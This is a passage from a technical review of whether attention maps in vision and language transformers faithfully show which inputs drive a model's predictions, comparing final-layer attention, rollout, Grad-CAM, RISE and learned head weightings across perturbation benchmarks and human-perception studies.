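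Kadem and Zheng favour removing whole attention heads and measuring the loss in performance. This can show that a head matters, but a small loss is ambiguous because another head may do the same work. Removing a head also does not show how it divided its attention among words or patches. A last-layer head could be essential to recognising dogs even if the brightest patch in its heat map contributed almost nothing, so showing that the head matters would not validate the heat map.

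## Whether high attention marks the inputs that matter: tests and human readers

People who overlay an attention map on an input expect the bright words or patches to matter more to the prediction than the dark ones. Perturbation tests can check this even if other attention weights would have given the same prediction. Most of the recent studies test rollout and only a few test the last layer's weights, so it matters which map each study used.

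### Early tests on text classifiers

The first such tests date from before transformers became dominant. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the highest attention weight in a text classifier to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. For comparison, they did the same with a randomly chosen weight. Usually neither change affected the prediction. When only one did, it was more often zeroing the highest weight.

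They also removed weights one at a time, from highest to lowest, until the decision changed. This often took a large share of the weights, and removing them in an order based on gradients often changed the decision with fewer removals. They concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance. In a recurrent classifier, each position's vector also contains information from other words, so the result concerns positions more than words.

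Most people who show attention weights want to know which inputs mattered to the prediction. In *The Elephant in the Interpretability Room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) ask why anyone would use attention for this. Gradients, relevance propagation and input removal were all designed to measure which inputs mattered, and they account for the whole path from input to output, whereas attention is one step along it. Bastings and Filippova accept that attention is worth studying to learn what the attention layers do.

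Their question assigns the burden of proof correctly, but it doesn't settle which map is best. A method designed to measure importance can still measure it badly, and on some tests Grad-CAM and full LRP did worse than last-layer attention on a ViT.

### Tests on transformers from 2022 to 2024

*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu and colleagues, 2022) checks the direction of an input's effect. The test masks the input with the largest score in a map and records whether the model becomes less or more confident. If the score is positive and confidence rises, the map shows evidence against the prediction as evidence for it. Attention weights are never negative, so an attention map fails whenever its top input counted against the prediction. Most of the methods Liu and colleagues tested had such failures, and raw attention was among the worst. This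 is the problem in the fifth premise, measured here on trained models.

In the deletion and restoration tests in *XAI for Transformers*, last-layer attention did poorly on film reviews but fairly well on handwritten digits.

*On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SaCo, a coefficient that uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. The test divides the pixels into equal-sized groups, from the highest-scoring to the lowest, and removes one group at a time. In each pair of groups, removing the one with the higher total score should have the larger effect on the prediction. If group $i$ is the higher-scoring one and the total scores are $s_i$ and $s_j$, the pair contributes $s_i - s_j$ when this holds and $-(s_i - s_j)$ when it doesn't. SaCo is the sum of these contributions divided by the sum of their absolute values, so it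 lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose three groups have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and removing them lowers the predicted class's probability by 0.20, 0.30 and 0.05. The first group scores higher than the second, but removing it lowers the probability less, so that pair is in the wrong order and contributes −0.3. The other two pairs are in the right order and contribute 0.5 and 0.2, so the coefficient is 0.4 / 1.0 = 0.4. A map that exaggerates the difference between two groups is penalized more when it has them in the wrong order.

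Wu and colleagues found that attention-based maps scored markedly better when they used gradients and combined several layers, neither of which FinAtt does. They also found that the usual tests did not reliably distinguish advanced methods from random scores, which casts some doubt on every ranking based on those tests.

### Final-layer attention on wafers and factory parts

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) ran one of the few direct tests of FinAtt since then. They trained a small ViT to recognise defects on semiconductor wafers. Their dataset, WM-811K, has about 173,000 labelled wafer maps, 64 × 64 pixel images showing which chips on a wafer passed and which failed. The ViT sorts these maps into eight defect patterns and a defect-free class. It has 12 layers with three heads each and cuts each image into 256 patches.

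Their main measure is deletion AUC. They set pixels to zero in the order given by the map and plot the probability of the predicted class against the share of pixels removed, from 0 to 100%. The score is the area under that curve, and lower is better. If the probability stays at 0.9 until a fifth of the pixels are gone and then drops to 0, the area is 0.18. If it stays there until half are gone, the area is 0.45.

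They also tested a ViT on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of factory products, some with defects. This ViT was trained first on ImageNet and then to separate good products from defective ones. The table gives deletion AUC for the two ViTs.

| Order in which pixels are removed | Wafer maps | Factory products |
|---|---|---|
| Final-layer attention (FinAtt) | 0.367 | 0.857 |
| Rollout | 0.211 | 0.770 |
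| RISE | 0.093 | 0.656 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | not reported |
| Random | 0.480 | not reported |

On the wafers, FinAtt is clearly better than a random order, so the last layer's attention carries information about which pixels matter. Three networks trained from different random starting values gave similar scores of 0.340, 0.401 and 0.359. But FinAtt covers only about 30% of the distance from the random order to RISE, compared with about 70% for rollout. Combining the layers helped much more here than in the ImageNet tests of Chefer and colleagues, where a version of their method restricted to the last layer did almost as well as the full method.

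RISE blacks out random parts of an image 4,000 times, records the probability of the chosen class each time, and gives high scores to pixels that were visible when the probability was high. It uses neither attention nor gradients. Its method is close to what the deletion test does, so RISE has an advantage on that test. It needs 4,000 runs of the network for each image, compared with one for an attention map.

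Jia and colleagues interpret the wafer results using what they call the native-readout hypothesis. They argue that an explanation should be more faithful if it uses the quantities the model itself uses to move information to the classifier, such as attention weights, than if it reconstructs importance from gradients. They attribute about 42% of rollout's advantage over Grad-CAM on convolutional networks to this direct use of the model's own quantities and about 52% to the use of all layers.

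The 42% figure comes from comparing FinAtt with Grad-CAM on the same ViT, which may be unfair to Grad-CAM. They applied Grad-CAM at the last encoder layer. If they used that layer's output, every patch vector has a gradient of zero, because the classifier receives only [CLS]. One of their figures shows a blank Grad-CAM map for the ViT, which they describe as expected, and they checked for non-zero gradients only in the two convolutional networks. A blank map ranks the pixels arbitrarily, which would explain why Grad-CAM scored close to the random order. In that case, the comparison shows that FinAtt is better than chance, which the comparison with the random order had already shown, and provides little evidence about gradients.

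The competing methods on other networks were also weak. On one convolutional network, Grad-CAM scored 0.486 and a random order scored 0.498; on the other, Grad-CAM scored 0.544 and a random order scored 0.508. Rollout beat these maps by a large margin, but most of that margin is its lead over a random order.

#### When blanking an image looks like a defect

On the factory products, FinAtt had the worst score of the three methods in the table. Jia and colleagues suggest that the attention of a network pre-trained on ImageNet only partly matches the fine-tuned classifier's decisions. Rankings on this dataset are also hard to trust, because RISE's deletion AUC rose from 0.656 to 0.989 when they gave it a finer grid of masks (16 × 16 instead of 8 × 8), though they used only 50 images for the finer grid.

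An area of 0.989 means that the network remained almost certain of its prediction while nearly all of the image was blanked out. The test images all showed defective products, and blanked-out pixels probably look like a defect to this network, so removing evidence for "defective" would also add new evidence for it. FinAtt's score of 0.857 therefore does not show that it failed to find the defect, and without a score for removing pixels in random order, we cannot tell whether it is better than chance.

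The photographs come with outlines of the real defects, so the study could also measure how well the maps overlapped with them. Rollout's maps overlapped most, with an intersection over union of 0.244. RISE reached 0.116 on the same ViT, and Grad-CAM reached 0.102 to 0.141 on the other three networks. These values are low partly because the study set each map's threshold at its median, so roughly half of every image counted as highlighted even when the defect was small. The study does not give this score for FinAtt.

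On the same photographs, rollout was the best of these maps at finding the defect but worse than RISE at predicting what would change the output. Jia and colleagues conclude that agreement with the true defect and faithfulness to the model are separate goals. That is sound in general, but the deletion test may have been too distorted to prove it here.

### Rollout in two benchmarks of 2026

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 methods on eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with outlines of the objects. They tested rollout but not FinAtt. Rollout could be applied only to ViT-B/16, because the other six transformers have no [CLS] token whose attention covers the whole image, and the eighth network is convolutional. Several of those transformers also restrict attention to small windows or replace softmax altogether. FinAtt would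 have had the same problem, so it can't be applied in its usual form to many current image models.

They measured localisation with the Pointing Game, which counts how often the brightest pixel of a map falls inside a box drawn around the object. They measured stability by changing the image slightly and recording how much the map changed. The table shows some of the results for ViT-B/16.

| Method | Pointing Game (higher is better) | Change in the map (lower is better) |
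|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.64 | 0.090 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.65 | 2.692 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.186 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 0.926 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 0.85 | 0.699 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 1.939 |

A randomly placed point falls inside the box 61% of the time, because the objects are large and usually near the centre. Rollout's 64% is barely better. Rollout was also by far the most stable method, but Nishankar and colleagues observe that its maps were nearly flat. A map that gave every pixel the same score for every image would be perfectly stable but explain nothing, so stability is a merit only if the map is also informative.

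Grad-CAM's stability score shows how much such numbers depend on software details. When the test was rerun on 100 images with a different implementation, the average change on ViT-B/16 was 0.27 instead of 1.94. The Pointing Game difference, between 0.64 and 0.93, is more convincing because the Grad-CAM map in that test came from a layer where the patch vectors still had gradients.

A second paper with the same first author, *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026), adds a network and a variant. It proposes a form of relevance propagation for transformers that depart from the original ViT, for example by using windows or merging patches. It tests this on ten networks against 14 other methods, and FinAtt is again not among them. On the two networks with a [CLS] token, the attention-based maps had these Pointing Game scores:

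| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Attention with gradients | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| HiLRP | 0.70 | 0.90 |

On DeiT-B, a ViT with a different training procedure, rollout did worse than a random point would. Adding gradients, which take the class into account, raised the score by 0.38 on DeiT-B and 0.10 on the other network. The gain on DeiT-B is larger than one might expect from photographs with a single main object, where the class hardly affects the location. Part of it may arise because gradients also suppress positions that have little effect on the output, even if those positions receive large attention weights.

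The two papers' Pointing Game scores very probably come from the same runs, so they don't give independent support for these results. For 11 of the 13 methods the papers share, the scores agree to the second decimal on every network they have in common. However, one paper reports a sample of 1,000 images and the other reports 100 for the full comparison. With 100 images, a score of 0.64 would have a standard error of about 0.05, and rollout on ViT-B could not be distinguished from chance.

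### Why the tests themselves are in dispute

Every test that removes inputs has to replace them with something, and the choice of replacement can determine the ranking. Jia and colleagues repeated the wafer test with blurred pixels instead of zeros. Rollout's deletion AUC on the ViT, where lower is better, rose from 0.221, the best of the four networks, to 0.693, the second worst. Grad-CAM on one of the convolutional networks rose only from 0.486 to 0.559 and ranked first with blurred pixels.

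Jia and colleagues defend using zeros for wafers because zero is the background value and marks the absence of a chip. Blurring mixes a pixel with its neighbours, and a compact cluster of failed chips may survive it. Rollout's bright spots are small and sharp, so blurring them may leave most of the evidence in place. The defence is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to photographs, where no pixel value represents absence. They also admit that zeros inside a wafer produce patterns that don't occur in real data.

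When pixels in an image are replaced, a network's response reflects both the missing evidence and how much the altered image differs from its training data. Hooker and colleagues (2019) tried to separate these effects in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by retraining the network on images with the top-ranked pixels removed, so that the altered images resembled its training data. But the retrained network may have learned to use evidence that the original ignored, so the test measures what the data contain as much as what the original network used.

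#### Insertion and random maps

An insertion test reverses this process. It starts with an empty image and restores pixels from the highest score down, so the probability of the predicted class should rise early. *There is More to Attention* tested classifiers on photographs of Mexican buildings. Most of the methods below ranked nearly the same on deletion and insertion, as one would expect, but AttnLRP did not.

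| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.345 | 0.848 |
| Filtered rollout (RFEM) | 0.323 | 0.867 |
| RFEM with class gradients | 0.282 | 0.878 |
| Original method of Chefer and colleagues | 0.325 | 0.867 |
| AttnLRP | 0.315 | 0.552 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.414 | 0.820 |

AttnLRP beat rollout on deletion but was far behind it on insertion, so which method looks better depends on the test. The scores also vary a lot between images, with standard deviations of about 0.15 to 0.19 for deletion, so small differences in the table mean little.

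Random maps can score about as well as Grad-CAM on insertion. On the wafers, restoring pixels in a random order gave 0.494 for one of the convolutional networks and 0.453 for Swin, a window-based transformer, compared with 0.501 and 0.448 for Grad-CAM. A random order scatters pixels thinly over the whole image, which is often enough for a network to recognise the overall pattern, whereas with a good map one region is restored first and the network has to classify a mostly empty image. A high insertion score is hard to interpret unless the study also reports the score for a random order.

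#### A correlation made of noise

Faithfulness correlation, another common measure, removes random sets of pixels and computes the correlation, across sets, between the sum of the removed pixels' scores and the change in the output. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar and colleagues found average correlations between −0.072 and 0.085 for every method on every network, and a statistical test showed no significant difference between the methods. They attribute these results to the networks, which they consider so robust that masking an important region hardly changes the output.

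The test's settings are probably at least as much to blame. Each set contained 224 pixels, less than 0.5% of the image, so removing any one set could not change the output much. Each image also got only 20 sets. If the true correlation were zero, a correlation computed from 20 pairs would vary with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{19} \approx 0.23$, which matches the typical spread between images that Nishankar and colleagues report. They limit their conclusion to this configuration and say that other settings might change it. On the wafers, by comparison, removing the 10% of pixels that rollout ranked highest lowered the predicted class's probability by 0.49 on average, so a ViT's output can respond when enough of the right pixels are removed.

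#### Boxes, outlines and signs

Tests that use object locations avoid strange images, but they have other problems. On several networks, Grad-CAM's brightest pixel was inside the object's box in every image, for a score of 1.00. When Nishankar and colleagues measured how much of the map's brightness fell inside the object's exact outline, the same maps scored between 0.51 and 0.60, against 0.18 for a random map. They didn't compute this stricter measure for rollout. In *HiLRP*, they also tested a blurred spot fixed at the centre of every image, whatever the photograph showed. It scored better than all the real methods on two other measures of overlap.

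Both groups of tests also tend to hide the main weakness of attention maps, which is that they aren't class-specific. Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of every score before testing, so strong evidence against the predicted class counted the same as strong evidence for it, and a method that separates the two gained no advantage. They also explained only the predicted class, so a map that is the same for every class wasn't penalised. Rollout's weak results in the benchmark therefore have other causes, most likely those in the third and fourth premises.

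The disputes about testing don't vindicate FinAtt, because failing a flawed test is not evidence that a map is right. But they do mean that a claim such as "rollout is more faithful than Grad-CAM" is incomplete. Jia and colleagues recommend treating faithfulness as a property of the combination of model, explanation method and way of removing pixels, and the reversals in their own results are the best argument for doing so.

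### Learning which heads to trust

The attention maps so far have used fixed rules, such as averaging the last layer's heads. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) asked whether they could learn a better rule from removal experiments. Their method, AT2, estimates how much each earlier token influenced the text a language model generated.

They remove parts of the input for a set of training examples and record how the probability of the model's output changes. Then they fit a coefficient for each head in each layer so that the weighted attention predicts those changes. If $\theta_{\ell,h}$ is the coefficient of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, the score of an earlier token $j$ for the output at position $i$ is

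$$\mathrm{score}_j = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell,h}\, A^{(\ell,h)}_{ij} .$$

FinAtt is the special case in which every coefficient in the last layer is $1/H$ and all the others are zero. Different coefficients can change which patch ranks first. In the earlier example with two heads, head 1 gave weights of 0.50 and 0.10 to patches 1 and 2, and head 2 gave them 0.10 and 0.30, so the plain average ranked patch 1 first. With coefficients of 0.1 for head 1 and 0.9 for head 2, patch 1 gets 0.14 and patch 2 gets 0.28.

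Once Cohen-Wang and colleagues have fitted AT2's coefficients, they can apply it to a new text without removing any parts of that text. They report that AT2 performs about as well as methods that remove many parts of each new text, with much less computation. They also used it to find which passages of a long document a model had drawn on for an answer. When they deleted the less important passages and asked again, the answers improved.

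This is the strongest recent evidence for attention, since it shows that the weights contain a good deal of information about which inputs matter. It is also evidence against the usual practice of taking their plain average, because learning how to combine them would have helped little if that average worked well.

The coefficients are fitted to the effects of removal, so they also have the weaknesses of removal tests. The problem is probably milder than with blanked-out photographs, because deleting a sentence from a document leaves a text that a language model could plausibly encounter. Like FinAtt's formula, AT2's does not include the class for any single position, so AT2 can find the passages that influenced an answer without showing which of them made it less likely.

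#### Filtering the heads

*There is More to Attention* improves a map by discarding weak values instead of learning coefficients. RFEM, its filtered form of rollout, multiplies the layers together separately for each head, so that a head with a clear pattern isn't averaged with flat ones. For each head, *There is More to Attention* computes the mean $\mu_h$ and standard deviation $\sigma_h$ of the resulting values and sets a threshold of

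$$\mu_h + K\sigma_h .$$

Values that reach the threshold become 1 and the rest become 0. If a head's values have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01, and $K$ is 2, the threshold is 0.04. Each head's 1s and 0s are then multiplied by that head's highest original value, and the map is the sum of the results across heads.

The filter removes much of the haze in a rollout map and slightly improved both the deletion and insertion scores in the table above. It treats rare, high values as the informative ones. This is wrong for an attention sink or a background patch that stores information about the whole image, and RFEM makes such spots stand out more.

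Multiplying the heads separately can also make the RFEM map depend on how the heads within each layer are numbered, which is arbitrary. A transformer mixes the outputs of one layer's heads before the next layer begins, so no information stays with "head 3" from the first layer to the last. Two networks that differ only in head numbering would compute the same predictions but could have different RFEM maps. Averaging the heads first avoids this problem.

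### What people make of the maps

*There is More to Attention* also compared the maps with human gaze. In an earlier experiment, eye trackers had recorded where people looked as they identified the architectural style of Mexican buildings in photographs. The recordings cover 284 images. The average correlation between gaze and map was 0.489 for RFEM with class gradients, 0.450 for RFEM, 0.417 for AttnLRP, 0.410 for rollout and 0.388 for Grad-CAM.

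By this standard, attention maps are about as plausible as the alternatives. That may be part of their appeal, since a map that follows human gaze looks sensible. But people look at a building's outline and doorways partly because of how human vision works, and the classifier needn't rely on the same features. The paper argues that a map can be useful to its readers without being strictly faithful. This is true for some purposes, but a gaze score can't show when a map has misled its reader.

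Carvallo and colleagues (2025) asked medical experts about attention weights in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*. The experts, who came from several disciplines, classified research articles by study design, for example as a systematic review or a randomised trial. They saw the predictions that XLNet, a transformer, had made for the same articles, along with its attention weights on the words. The researchers varied how they displayed the weights because, according to an earlier rule of thumb in data visualisation, people judge lengths more precisely than colours or brightness.

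The model classified the articles accurately, but the experts did not find the attention weights particularly helpful for explaining its predictions. The display format strongly affected how helpful they found the weights. They preferred brighter text or a coloured background to bars, although bars show the values more precisely.

The preference for colour is a little worrying, because readers liked the display that makes it hardest to see whether one word has twice the weight of another. The choice of display can therefore make the same weights seem a better explanation. But the study measured perceived helpfulness, so it doesn't show whether the weights were faithful or whether a more faithful map would have helped the experts more. Articles on a randomised trial usually contain a phrase identifying it as one, and an expert who has seen that phrase before can find it without a map.

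A specialist's judgment can also conflict with the removal tests, as it did when Rahnfeld and colleagues added the skip connection to rollout in their lymph-node study. They compared rollout with integrated gradients, RISE and ViT-Shapley, which trains a second network to estimate each patch's Shapley value. Rollout and integrated gradients both produced artefacts. ViT-Shapley gave the most reliable maps and the best deletion and insertion scores, and was faster once trained. False alarms waste the time of a pathologist deciding whether a bright region deserves another look, even if the method has a high average score on removal tests.

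### Where a class-agnostic map is enough

To crop a photograph to its main object, or direct an inspector to a scratch on a metal part, a map only has to show the location, not explain a decision. The class is irrelevant or already known. Rollout's overlap with the defects in MVTec AD and the object outlines in DINO's maps suggest that attention can help with such tasks. But on ViT-B, rollout located objects hardly better than a random point, so anyone who plans to use attention this way should first compare their own model's maps with a few dozen outlines. That comparison is enough, because these uses only need the map to match the object.

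Speed matters in some of these uses. In the tests of Nishankar and colleagues, rollout took 41 milliseconds per image, RISE took 670 milliseconds, and a systematic occlusion test took 11 seconds. Jia and colleagues therefore suggest fast maps for a first look and RISE for audits that can run overnight. Grad-CAM was faster than rollout, at 27 milliseconds, so speed isn't a reason to prefer attention to every alternative.

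Attention maps can also suggest hypotheses to test. On the wafers, rollout repeatedly highlighted spots along the circular edge, whichever defect the wafer had. Jia and colleagues suspect that the network attends to the border between wafer and background there, and that the spots are unrelated to any class. An engineer could check this by changing only the chips near the edge. If the logits hardly change, the highlighted spots were not a reason for the prediction. A large change in one defect class's logit would show that the edge affects that class, which the map alone could not establish.
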